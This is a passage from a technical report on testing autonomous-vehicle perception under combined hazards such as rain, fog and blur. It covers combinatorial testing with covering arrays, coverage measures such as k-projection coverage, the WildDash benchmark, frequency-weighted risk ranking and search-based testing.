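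The shorter list would be enough if the sensors failed independently and the system could cope with losing any one of them, but heavy rain affects several at once. According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a test set for driving in bad weather, such weather reduces the contrast of camera images and makes lidar data sparse and unstable. Radar is less affected but shows shapes only coarsely.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared cause can increase joint misses. Suppose it rains heavily 5 per cent of the time. In heavy rain, the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in five, and otherwise they miss none. Each sensor then misses 1 per cent of pedestrians overall. An analyst who treated them as independent would expect both to miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. The true figure is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 20 in 10,000, even if the misses are independent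 while it rains.

Some deviations are in the relation between sensors, so they would not appear on any single sensor's worksheet. In this example, a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour (20 metres per second) approaches a pedestrian standing still in the road.

| Parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: contrast | Less | Rain blurs the pedestrian's outline | The camera misses the pedestrian |
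| Lidar: returning pulses | Less | Rain scatters the light | Too few points to recognise a person |
| Radar: echo | Less | Slush covers the sensor | The system loses its best distance reading in rain |
| Camera and lidar: relative timing | Late | The image is 0.1 seconds older than the scan | The pedestrian appears in two places 2 metres apart |
| All sensors: shared clock | Late | All data are 0.1 seconds old | All three agree on a distance that is 2 metres too long |
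| All sensors: agreement | Part of | Only the radar reports an object | A majority vote discards the correct report |

The two timing rows show why checking for disagreement between sensors isn't enough. The check can detect a delay in the camera alone, but not an equal delay in all three sensors, because their data would still agree. Heavy rain could produce the combination in the last row, since it affects the camera and the lidar but leaves the radar working.

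A team can keep the list short by using the shared cause as the parameter. "More rain" then gets a single row, where the team records the effect on each sensor. Ten shared causes with two guidewords each would add 20 rows, however many sensors the vehicle has. The team still has to think of the causes, and the taxonomy of faults across sensor types in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) could help with that. Coinciding causes, such as rain and an already misaligned camera, would still need their own rows.

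Simulated tests can miss causes that affect several sensors at once. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) notes that bad weather in the CARLA simulator mainly affects the camera and leaves the lidar and radar data ideal. A simulated downpour then causes a deviation in only one sensor, and a fused system will probably look safer than it is. The researchers therefore added rain and fog to the lidar data. They left the radar data unchanged because earlier measurements had found only negligible effects on radar.

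### Degrading several inputs together

Several recent benchmarks deliberately corrupt data from more than one sensor. *MSC-Bench* (2025) applies 16 kinds of corruption to six 3D object detectors and four map-building systems. Both kinds of system were highly vulnerable, particularly when disruptions coincided. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tested detectors trained only on clean data. Corrupting the lidar data reduced accuracy more than corrupting the camera images. Every detector lost more accuracy when heavy fog, snow and motion blur affected both sensors than when only one sensor's data was corrupted.

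Fusion does not guarantee protection against a single fault either. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that systems merging camera and lidar data into one bird's-eye view perform substantially worse when either input is missing or corrupted.

When two sensors are damaged, a hazard analyst needs to know whether the joint loss is larger than the sum of the two separate losses. If it isn't, an analysis of each sensor alone could predict it. An experiment in *M3-Test* allows this comparison for images and text. Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about pictures. They degraded the picture in 20 ways, such as blur, and the question in 20 ways, such as typing errors, then tried all 400 combinations.

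| Model | Accuracy, clean | One input degraded | Both degraded | Passed every single test but failed a joint one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1% | 67.9% | 66.6% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.5% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6% | 74.3% | 73.0% | 26% |

The last column covers only the questions that a model answered correctly in the clean version and in all 40 single tests.

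On average, the losses add up. Qwen2.5-VL lost about 2.1 percentage points when one input was degraded and 4.2 when both were. For all four models, the average loss from degrading both inputs was within a tenth of a point of the sum of the average losses from degrading pictures and questions separately. Judging by these averages alone, testing each input separately would be enough.

However, more than a quarter of the individual questions that the two Qwen models had answered correctly with each deviation alone failed with at least one combination. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred and when the question contained a few misread letters, but answered "Brown" with both. Part of the effect arises because each question was tested with 400 combinations and only 40 single deviations. Random variation explains little of it, because about 95 per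 cent or more of the affected questions failed again when Wan and Wang reran the failed tests.

The Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the joint tests on these questions, so a team that tried only a few combinations would probably have missed most of the affected questions. Choosing the most severe combinations helped, but 11 to 14 per cent of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength still failed at a milder one.

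## Covering combinations without listing them all

Wan and Wang could run all 400 combinations because they varied only a picture and a question. That is impossible with dozens of parameters, but one test can cover many combinations. For example, a photograph of someone running through rain at dusk covers running with rain, running with dusk, and rain with dusk.

In combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, testers choose a number t, such as two for pairs, and look for a short list of tests in which every combination of values for any t inputs appears at least once. This is called t-wise coverage, and the list is called a covering array.

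### Nine tests instead of 81

In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues give the example of a program with four parameters that each take three values. Testing every combination takes 3^4 = 81 tests, but nine are enough to cover every pair of values for any two parameters. This table applies the same pattern to a pedestrian detector, with "normal" as one of the three values. A normal umbrella is an ordinary one held upright.

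| Test | Light | Camera exposure | Walking speed | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| 2 | normal | less | less | tilted forward |
| 3 | normal | more | more | golf umbrella |
| 4 | less | normal | less | golf umbrella |
| 5 | less | less | more | normal |
| 6 | less | more | normal | tilted forward |
| 7 | more | normal | more | tilted forward |
| 8 | more | less | normal | golf umbrella |
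| 9 | more | more | less | normal |

Any two columns of the table contain all nine pairs of values, each exactly once. There are six pairs of columns, so the nine tests cover 54 pairs of values. No shorter list would work, because light and exposure alone have nine pairs. However, the tests cover only 36 of the 108 triples. For example, no test combines less light, less exposure and less speed.

The saving grows with the number of parameters. A test with four parameters covers six pairs, while a test with 20 covers 190. Lanus and Freeman note in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025) that if t and the number of values per parameter stay the same, the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

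### From guidewords to values

To build such a table, a team has to turn each guideword into a value. "Less light" must become something a photographer or a simulator can produce, such as 10 lux. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus et al., 2022) states the general rule that testers must divide any continuous quantity into a finite set of values. If "less light" means dusk, passing the test gives no evidence about how the model performs on a moonless night. A guideword with several meanings needs several values, so "other than" applied to the umbrella might give one value for a tilted umbrella and another for one held by a cyclist.

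Some combinations of values contain only one deviation, or none. Of the 54 pairs in the table, 24 combine two deviations, 24 combine a deviation with a normal value, and six combine two normal values. In many published lists, nearly all the values are ordinary ones such as "morning" and "cloudy". Covering pairs of these ordinary values is a good way to check that a model works throughout its operational design domain, but it doesn't show what happens when something departs from that domain.

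Covering arrays also suit ordinary values better than deviations. Tests 2 to 9 in the table each contain exactly three deviations, and no test contains only one or two. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in test 5, where the scene is dark, the image is underexposed and the pedestrian is running. The tester can't tell which of the three mattered. Test 5 is also the only test that combines a dark scene with a running pedestrian, so if underexposure alone caused the failure, that pair remains effectively untested.

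Longer lists make this worse. With 17 guidewords and a normal value, each of CV-HAZOP's 52 parameters would have 18 values. A covering array for pairs needs at least 18^2 = 324 tests, compared with 383,214 if each pair of deviations had its own test. But if each value appears about equally often, an average test departs from normal in 49 of the 52 parameters. Nobody could photograph such a scene, and a detector's failure on it would be uninformative.

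If a team allowed at most three deviations per test, each test would cover at most three pairs of deviations, so the list would need at least 127,738 tests. Every scene has a time of day, a type of weather and a road surface, so combining many ordinary values in one image has no drawback, whereas adding more deviations changes the result of the test.

### Twenty-one tests for a street crossing

Engineers at Bosch, a German car parts supplier, applied the method to road scenes in 2020. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues start with a scene in which a child steps into the road at a junction in front of an approaching car. They describe variations of the scene in a Zwicky box, a grid that lists the dimensions of a problem and the alternatives for each.

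Their box has ten dimensions. Seven describe the surroundings: time of day, haze or fog, street condition, sky, rain, reflections on the road, and shadows. The other three describe the person: age (adult or child), movement (walking, jogging or cycling), and contrast with the background (strong or weak). Most values are ordinary, though a HAZOP team might count an icy street or weak contrast as a deviation.

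The box has 11,520 combinations. Gladisch and colleagues add a constraint that a wet or icy road always reflects light, which leaves 9,216. They enter the box into PICT, an open-source program that generates covering arrays.

| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 321 | 21 |
| Triples | 2,217 | 73 |
| Fours | 9,866 | 210 |
| Fives | 29,600 | 544 |
| Sixes | 60,704 | 1,224 |
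| Sevens | 84,112 | 2,484 |
| Eights | 75,424 | 4,393 |
| All ten dimensions | 9,216 | 9,216 |

Even the list for eights took only 11 seconds to generate. The list for pairs is close to the shortest possible, because combining the five street conditions with the four times of day already takes 20 tests. Covering triples takes about three and a half times as many tests as covering pairs, and each dimension added to the combinations after that multiplies the number by two or three.

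To see whether the planning was worth the effort, the engineers compared these lists with random selection, as a stand-in for driving around and collecting whatever comes up. Over 100 trials, 21 random tests, the same number as in the planned list, missed about 28.5 pairs on average and covered about 91 per cent. Fifty tests missed about 3.2 pairs, and 100 tests usually missed none. Random selection therefore needed almost five times as many tests as the planned list to cover nearly all the pairs. Ordinary driving would probably do worse than random selection, because a random generator picks icy streets as often as dry ones, while a real car encounters them less often.

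Covering arrays also make it easy to extend an existing collection of tests. The eight scenarios Bosch started with covered 175 of the 321 pairs, and PICT covered the rest with only 15 more tests. In a larger example, a model of roads and lanes had 15 dimensions and 1.8 trillion possible states, but 420 tests covered all 6,604 pairs. Adding road friction, with four values, quadrupled the number of states but left the number of tests at 420, because the tests already needed for the other dimensions could also cover the pairs involving friction. Reusing the old tests with friction fixed at "normal" required another 63.

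The engineers also measured two public collections of street images. Neither had detailed records of weather or light, so they used the labels annotators had attached to objects. Each type of label, such as "bus" or "tunnel", became a yes-or-no dimension, and an object counted as present if it filled at least 50 pixels.

| Collection | Images | Types of label | Pairs to cover | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
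| Cityscapes, training images | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation images | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

For Cityscapes, 13 well-chosen images could in principle cover every pair, but 2,307 real ones left out a tenth of the pairs. Some of the gaps are only technical. A label for the camera car itself had the same value in every training image, so half of its possible pairs could never appear. A more informative gap is that the validation images contain no tunnel, so a good validation score is no evidence that a model works near one.

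These high percentages need careful interpretation because pairwise coverage depends on which parameters are listed. If the list includes only objects, an image with a bus and a bridge covers that pair whether the picture is sharp or ruined by glare. KITTI contained only 26 per cent of the relevant hazards on the original CV-HAZOP list. Although KITTI is a different collection, the contrast is probably due mainly to the choice of parameters.

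### Giving some combinations more weight

Ordinary t-wise coverage asks for one test of a dry road at noon and one test of a wet road at night, although the second is more likely to cause trouble. Cheng and colleagues let experts assign a whole-number weight to each value. In their measure, k-projection coverage, k plays the same role as t, and a combination needs as many images as the product of its values' weights. The coverage of a dataset is

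Σ min(n_c, w_c) / Σ w_c

where the sums run over every possible combination c of values of any k conditions, n_c is the number of images that contain c, and w_c is the number required. Suppose experts give "dry" a weight of 1, "wet" 3, "day" 1 and "night" 2.

| Combination | Images required | Images in the dataset | Images counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Dry night | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 | 0 |
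| Wet day | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wet night | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 4 |

The dataset has more images than the total required, but its coverage is only 4/12, or 33 per cent, because nine of the dry daytime images are surplus.

Cheng and colleagues' example has 20 conditions with three values each, which gives 3,486,784,401 complete scenes. With every weight set to 1, it has 1,710 pairs and C(20,3) × 3^3 = 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 triples. They give 10,260 triples, apparently because they multiplied 1,140 by 9 instead of 27, but this doesn't affect their argument. For n conditions with v values each and a largest weight of β, covering every combination of k conditions requires at most C(n,k) × v^k × β^k images. If k is fixed, this bound grows as a power of n, whereas the number of complete scenes, v^n, grows exponentially.

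Constraints make the measure harder to compute. A rule such as "a road with one lane has no second lane" excludes some combinations, and several rules together can exclude others that no single rule excludes. Counting every complete scene that the rules allow is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. For a fixed k, a program only has to check whether each small combination can occur, which is a problem in the easier class NP. Without constraints, the calculation takes polynomial time.

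Choosing the best images to add is also difficult. For k = 1, Cheng and colleagues give a fast procedure that finds the smallest set. For k = 3, they prove that even deciding whether one new image could raise the coverage to a given level is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program therefore uses a standard optimisation package to search for each new scene, looking for the one that would raise coverage most. PICT produces its lists in seconds partly because it doesn't guarantee the shortest possible list.

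The program was tested on a detector for the car in front. Weather had three values, and five other conditions, such as whether the lane was straight or curved, had two each. Starting from five existing images, the program proposed six more, which a driving simulator produced. The 11 images covered all 69 possible pairs of values, while covering every possible complete scene would have taken 72 images.

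### Do a few factors explain most failures?

Stopping at pairs or triples makes sense only if few failures depend on more factors than that. The evidence that few do comes from conventional software. Gladisch and colleagues cite work by Kuhn and colleagues on programs for spacecraft and medical devices, among others, in which many errors depended on only one or two inputs. Cody and colleagues make the stronger claim that a limited number of interactions cause nearly all software failures.

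We can expect this of software because programmers write explicit rules, such as "if the valve is open and the pressure is low, start the pump". If that rule is wrong, the fault appears whenever those two conditions hold, whatever the other inputs are. A neural network that detects pedestrians has no such rule and instead adds up weak evidence from many pixels, so small losses can accumulate. Suppose a detector's confidence is normally 0.9, it reports a pedestrian above 0.5, and each of several deviations lowers its confidence by 0.15. Any two deviations leave the confidence at 0.6, so the detector passes every test of a pair, but any three lower it to 0.45 and the detector misses the pedestrian.

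Several experiments bear on whether the premise holds for learned models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues treated the activity of individual artificial neurons as the parameters in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They found combinatorial testing useful, but they tried only pairs and left open how t, the number of parameters combined, affects the number of defects found.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three networks that steer a car from camera images. They took 19 road images and altered each in seven ways, such as blurring, brightening or rotating it, with ten settings per alteration. They kept only the settings that, applied alone, changed the steering angle by no more than 2.5 degrees in all three networks. They then used a covering array for pairs to choose which of these changes to combine.

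For one image, 29 of 121 combined tests moved the steering angle of the Autumn network by more than 2.5 degrees, and 95 did so for the Chauffeur network. The third network, Rambo, stayed within that limit on every test for eight of the 19 images. Testing each change separately would therefore have missed a great deal. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the results as initial support for the idea that a small number of changes triggers failures, but the experiment can't establish that. One test could apply up to seven changes, and seven shifts of half a degree in the same direction are enough to cross the limit. Rotating or moving an image may also change the correct steering angle, so some of the "failures" may be reasonable responses.

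Training can be organised around combinations too. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on clean images and on six separate types of corruption, including blur, noise and low contrast, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions. Training a network to represent an image the same way whichever corruption it has, a common remedy, helped only marginally, and networks that came closer to that goal on single corruptions were not reliably better on combinations. A network with a separate correcting module for each corruption did consistently better, but the researchers told it which modules to use, and a car driving in fog would not be given that information. For a hazard analyst, this means that a model's good behaviour under each deviation alone is a poor guide to its behaviour under several.

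Lanus and Freeman describe evidence that pairs also matter in training data. A model trained to find aircraft in images of Southern California did worse in Northern California, but one trained on the northern images did not lose accuracy in the south. The northern images covered more of the pairs found in the southern images than vice versa. In another experiment, with altered handwritten digits, a model performed better on test images whose combinations had all appeared in training. These results suggest that a missing pair is a useful warning, but they don't show that covering pairs is enough, and the northern and southern images differ in more than their pair coverage.

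Wan and Wang provide the most direct test of covering arrays, because their full set of results shows what a shorter list of tests would have revealed. They described each combination by four factors: the type and strength of the picture damage, and the type and strength of the text damage. With five types and four strengths for each input, a covering array that includes every pair of factor values needs 25 tests.

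They built 64 such arrays and counted how many of the vulnerable questions, those that failed only in combination, each would have exposed.

| Model | 25 random tests | 25 tests from a covering array | 25 tests, strongest damage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 55% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Covering arrays did better than chance but missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest damage first beat the best of the 64 arrays for every model. Wan and Wang explain that the failures occur at particular combinations of settings across all four factors, which a list built around pairs can easily skip.

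The result also shows that pairwise coverage depends heavily on how a team defines its parameters. If the 20 damaged versions of a picture are values of one parameter and the 20 versions of a question are values of another, covering all pairs takes all 400 tests. Splitting each version into type and strength reduces the number to 25. Both lists have "100 per cent pairwise coverage" of the same material, but the 400-test list finds about twice as many vulnerable questions.

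### Predicting larger combinations from pairs

Testers can try to predict the results of larger combinations instead of assuming that they add nothing new. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs every test with one or two changes to the input and estimates the results for three or more.

Suppose an image can have three kinds of change, such as blur, contrast and scale, each at a severity from 0 to 5. That gives 6^3 = 216 tests: one with no change, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with all three. The result of each test is the proportion of images that the model still classifies correctly. If the changes acted independently, the results for combined changes could be predicted by multiplying the results for single changes. For example, if three different changes gave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 separately, the first two together should give 0.72, and all three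 should give 0.504.

The program's designers don't expect independence to hold in general, so they run the 91 tests with at most two changes and use the results to train a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees. They use the forest to estimate the scores of the other 125 tests. They tried this on five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs, small photographs and objects in street scenes, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They also ran all the remaining tests to compare the estimates with the true scores.

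More than 90 per cent of the estimates were within 0.1 of the true score, but this overstates the forest's accuracy on new tests because 91 of the 216 tests had supplied its training data. A harder check uses the 27 tests in which all three changes have a severity of at least 3, none of which were in the training data. Across the five tasks, the largest error in the average score for those tests was 0.109, or about 11 percentage points. The method cut the number of images the model had to process by 58 per cent. Stopping each test once its score had settled increased the reduction to between 62 and 83 per cent on four of the tasks.

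The program can also handle four kinds of change. This gives 1,296 tests, of which 171 have at most two changes, and the errors were no larger than with three kinds. Training on the smaller combinations worked better than training on the same number of tests chosen at random. Adding some triples improved the estimates further, so the pairs had missed some information. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail where three changes interact in a way that pairs don't reveal, and that it can't yet detect these cases automatically. They suggest reserving some of the tests for triples.

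This is the best support so far for relying on pairs, but it concerns averages, which in Wan and Wang's tests did not reveal the individual questions that failed. An engineer can probably learn a lot from pairs about how much accuracy a model will lose in fog, rain and darkness, but needs to test the larger combinations as well to find out which pedestrians it will miss.

An error of 11 percentage points may also be too large for a safety decision, because it is the difference between missing one pedestrian in 20 and missing about one in six.

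### One image per combination

Covering arrays also don't control variation outside their chosen dimensions, and increasing t doesn't change that. One of the Bosch tests specifies a child on foot, in daylight, on a dry street under a cloudy sky, with no fog or rain, a shadow but no reflection on the road, and high contrast. The test sets all ten dimensions, but millions of different images fit the description. The child might be near or far away, half hidden by a car, or wearing a carnival costume.

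In conventional software, every input in such a cell may follow the same path through the program, so one test can reasonably stand for the rest. But a learned model can succeed on one image in the cell and fail on another. Wan and Wang found this problem even with simple changes to text, because their levels of typing error differ in which letters they affect as well as in strength. For Qwen2.5-VL, combining the strongest image damage with the second-strongest text damage exposed more than half of the vulnerable questions that the strongest combinations had missed.

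If a model fails on 10 per cent of the images in a cell, testing one randomly chosen image has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent images all pass is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 29 images when the model fails on one in ten, and 299 when it fails on one in a hundred.

Lanus and Freeman point out that early coverage measures record only whether a combination is present, although a model that learns statistically also depends on how often the combination appears. They add that testing AI may require more data than testing ordinary software. As far as they know, nobody has yet adapted for AI the combinatorial methods that trace a failure to the combination responsible.

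Cheng and colleagues intended their weights to express importance, but the weights can also raise the number of images. Giving every value a weight of 18 would require 18 × 18 = 324 images for each pair, enough to detect a failure rate of one in a hundred with the same confidence.

This takes relatively few images, because each image still counts towards many pairs. Repeating the 21 Bosch tests with 299 different images each would take 6,279 images, fewer than one for each of the 9,216 complete scenes. Using a new covering array in each round would be better, because the same pair would then appear with different values of the other eight dimensions. The images must also vary in ways the list doesn't mention, because 300 simulated pictures of the same child in the same coat, with the same parked car behind, would meet the required number but be little better evidence than one.

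## Filtering, grouping and ranking the deviations

Even a short list of combinations can need more images and hours than a project has, so engineers must decide what to leave out and what to examine first. They can drop irrelevant entries and merge similar ones, rank entries by frequency and harm, use an optimiser to search for failures, or use a language model to write and rate the entries. Each method saves a lot of work, but merging hides causes, ranking relies on estimates that are least reliable for rare events, a search can overlook a whole type of accident, and language models write entries faster than people can check them.

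### Merging the checklist into ten groups

Relevance filtering cut the CV-HAZOP list from 947 entries to 289 for stereo vision, and Molloy and McDermid save rows by moving to the next guideword when one repeats earlier results. *WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) tests programs that label every pixel of a road scene, one image at a time, so the team dropped most CV-HAZOP entries about timing. They reworded the remaining relevant entries for this task and merged them into ten groups, such as blur, overexposure and particles in the air.

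The hazards were merged because real footage doesn't contain enough examples of each one to test it separately, and because one visible effect can have several causes. A blurred image, for example, may come from a moving camera or an out-of-focus lens, and someone labelling the image often can't tell which.

Each image has a severity level of none, low or high for each group. "High" means that the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes the appearance of people or vehicles. The images are frames from dashboard-camera videos on YouTube. From about 1,800 candidates, the team chose 141 "positive" test images, which the program should be able to label.

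They added 15 "negative" tests, which a program should recognise as outside its task and mark as invalid. Five are altered street scenes, such as one turned upside down, five are noise or blank surfaces, such as a white wall, and five show something else entirely, such as an aquarium. A correct label also counts where one exists, as for the upside-down road. In HAZOP terms, these tests apply "other than" to the whole image.

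To measure the effect of a hazard, the benchmark calculates a program's score separately for the images at each severity level:

impact = min(low, high) / max(none, low) − 1

In the first results, one network scored 32.2 on images with no overexposure, 23.5 on those with low overexposure and 17.0 on those with high overexposure. The impact is 17.0/32.2 − 1 = −0.47, a loss of 47 per cent. "Low" appears in both halves of the formula because those images are borderline cases. This formula comes from the website. The 2018 article mistakenly swaps "none" and "high", but its results fit the website's version.

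In April 2026 the WildDash leaderboard listed three programs. Its score measures how well a program recognises and outlines things, and it counts any positive impact as zero.

| Group | Examples | seamseg_rvcsubset | seamseg_mvd_ps | EffPS_b1bs4_RVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Motion, poor focus, compression | −21% | −19% | −9% |
| Coverage | Snow or leaves on the road | −23% | −18% | −9% |
| Distortion | Wide-angle lens | 0% | 0% | −6% |
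| Hood | The car's own bonnet in view | −5% | −9% | −7% |
| Occlusion | Objects partly hidden or cut off | −6% | −5% | −4% |
| Overexposure | Glare | −15% | −11% | −7% |
| Particles | Heavy rain, snow, fog | −22% | −42% | −29% |
| Windscreen | Raindrops, wipers, reflections | −39% | −39% | −33% |
| Underexposure | Night, twilight | −24% | −28% | −20% |
| Variations | Unusual-looking vehicles | −13% | −12% | −18% |

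A developer could use this table to decide what to fix first, which for two of the programs would be windscreen effects. But the table can't show whether raindrops, wipers or reflections caused the loss. The particles group is also too broad. Zendel and colleagues found that its results varied widely because it mixed fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and they planned to split it.

The impacts are also relative to each program's own performance, so a program that did equally badly on every image would have no impacts. EffPS_b1bs4_RVC has the smallest loss in six of the ten groups, but its score on the positive images is the lowest of the three.

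The formula also doesn't compare the same scene with and without a hazard. The network in the overexposure example scored 31.0 on images without blur and 32.8 on heavily blurred ones. Heavy blur is unlikely to help, so the blurred images were probably easier in other ways. Hazards that occur together cause a similar problem. A night scene in heavy rain, photographed through a wet windscreen, belongs to three groups, and a poor result on it lowers the score for all three.

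Grouping therefore makes single hazards manageable but leaves most combinations untested. Ten groups with three levels each allow 3^10 = 59,049 profiles, and 141 images can cover at most 141 of them, or 0.24 per cent. The leaderboard doesn't report scores for combinations. It could do so for the 45 pairs of groups, but many pairs would probably have too few images with both hazards at high severity.

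### Weighting conditions by frequency and harm

The WildDash impacts don't account for how often drivers meet each hazard. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that tests of a learned model must reflect these frequencies. Such a model will always make some mistakes, so a tester has to judge it by its error rate, which depends on the mix of test cases.

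Suppose a program recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer would see an accuracy of 90.7 per cent. Covering arrays can distort measured accuracy in the same way, because they may include icy roads as often as dry ones.

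Wiesbrock adds probabilities to an ontology of the operating conditions. Engineers first enter how often each value occurs on its own, using sources such as weather records. They then describe how the properties depend on one another, for instance that it doesn't snow in hot weather. Software searches for the joint distribution that keeps the individual frequencies and best fits these dependencies. This gives every cell a probability, and testers draw cells at random according to these probabilities.

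The umbrella example shows why the dependencies matter. Suppose it rains in 10 per cent of scenes and a pedestrian holds an open umbrella in 6 per cent. If software treated the two as independent, nine out of ten umbrellas would appear in dry weather. With the rule that umbrellas are open only in rain, the probabilities are:

- rain and an open umbrella, 6 per cent;
- rain and no open umbrella, 4 per cent;
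- dry weather and no open umbrella, 90 per cent;
- dry weather and an open umbrella, 0 per cent.

This is more realistic, but it also removes the person who uses an umbrella as a sunshade, a deviation produced by applying "no" to the same rule. Wiesbrock lets engineers loosen a dependency by adding "noise", which could give the sunshade a small probability, but somebody still has to realise that the rule has exceptions.

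Once deviations have probabilities, a team can rank them by risk, which Wiesbrock defines in the usual way as severity multiplied by the probability of failure. The ranking depends heavily on how the team measures severity. In this invented example, the system fails whenever any of four combinations occurs. The team rates severity first on a scale from 1 to 4, then by estimated harm, with the least serious result counted as 1.

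| Combination and result | Scenes per million | Grade | Frequency × grade | Harm | Frequency × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle and a dirty lens: the car brakes late but stops | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Dusk and worn lane markings: the car drifts onto the hard shoulder | 4,000 | 2 | 8,000 | 10 | 40,000 |
| Fog and a stationary car: the car runs into it | 300 | 3 | 900 | 200 | 60,000 |
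| Low sun and a running child: the car hits the child | 10 | 4 | 40 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If the team has time for only three combinations, ranking by grade drops the one involving the child. Ranking by estimated harm puts that combination first and drops the one involving worn lane markings. The grades are misleading here because multiplying by them makes hitting a child count as only four times as bad as braking late.

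The harm estimates are better but sensitive to errors in frequency. If low sun and a running child coincide in three scenes per million instead of ten, the product falls to 30,000 and the combination drops out again. Telling these two frequencies apart would take records of around a million scenes. It is therefore safer to keep every entry above a certain severity, however rare it seems, and rank only the rest.

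Rare combinations can disappear from the tests too. If testers draw 10,000 scenes according to frequency, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them will contain low sun and a running child. Yet 10,000 scenes isn't a small test. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number needed to estimate a failure rate p to within a margin d:

n ≥ (z/d)² × p

At 95 per cent confidence (z = 1.96), estimating a failure rate of about one in 1,000 to within 0.0005 takes about 15,400 scenes.

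Even when an average error rate is accurate, the rate for one group can be much higher, as with the pedestrians behind umbrellas. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, although the detector misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often.

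The remedy is to set a target for each group and test it separately, with the other conditions at their usual frequencies for that group. Engineers could do the same for running children in low sun. But if they did this for every pair or triple of conditions, the number of tests would grow as quickly as the number of combinations.

The method also assumes that the failure rate is about the same throughout each cell, and Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly make the cells fine enough for this in practice. Earlier experiments on a simple example suggested that even a rough model of frequencies is better than combinatorial selection. A thorough comparison with conventional methods is still to come.

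### Searching for failures

When scenes are sampled by how often they occur, most tests cover scenes that the system handles well. An optimiser instead uses each test result to choose conditions that are more likely to cause a failure. It needs a list of parameters, a simulator, and a score for how close each test came to an accident.

Researchers in Graz and their colleagues compared such a search with covering arrays. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, tested two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system in a simulator. Each scenario had up to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, with different positions and speeds. The search used a genetic algorithm, which works roughly like breeding:

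1. It creates 40 random scenarios and simulates them.
2. It scores each by the shortest time to collision, so a near miss scores better than a safe stop.
3. It repeatedly picks three scenarios at random and keeps the best one.
4. It swaps vehicles and pedestrians between some of these scenarios and changes a few values at random.
5. It simulates the new scenarios and repeats the process, stopping after five generations.

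Six such runs made one set of about 1,000 tests, and the researchers produced ten sets for each prototype. They distinguished five types of crash: one in which the car hit the vehicle in front, and four in which the front or side of the car hit one of the two pedestrians.

| Method | Tests per set | Failures, first prototype | Failures, second prototype | Crash types, first prototype | Crash types, second prototype |
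|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ten sets | 978 | 29–52 | 18–49 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| Search, ten sets | 897–1,024 | 104–267 | 109–661 | 2–5 | 3–4 |
| Covering array, pairs | 978 | 36 | 77 | 4 | 5 |
| Covering array, triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 1,898 | 5 | 5 |

With a similar number of tests, the search found far more failures than the other methods, but many were variations of the same crash. On the second prototype, none of the ten search sets included a frontal collision with the second pedestrian, while the covering array for triples produced 286. Klück and colleagues explain that the search concentrates on the crashes that are easiest to cause. The search covered only about 75 per cent of the pairs of values, compared with 80 per cent for random testing.

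The methods also differ in what a team learns if it finds no failures. After running a covering array for pairs, the team knows it has tried every listed pair at least once, but after a search it knows only that this search found nothing.

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) describes a newer method that tries to keep the search from repeating itself. The optimiser looks for images that the tested network labels badly and that differ from those it has already found. It does this by choosing the position and direction of a car in a simulator. The simulator produces a map of what each pixel should show, and a second network turns this map into a realistic street picture. The map also provides the correct labels, so nobody has to label the picture by hand.

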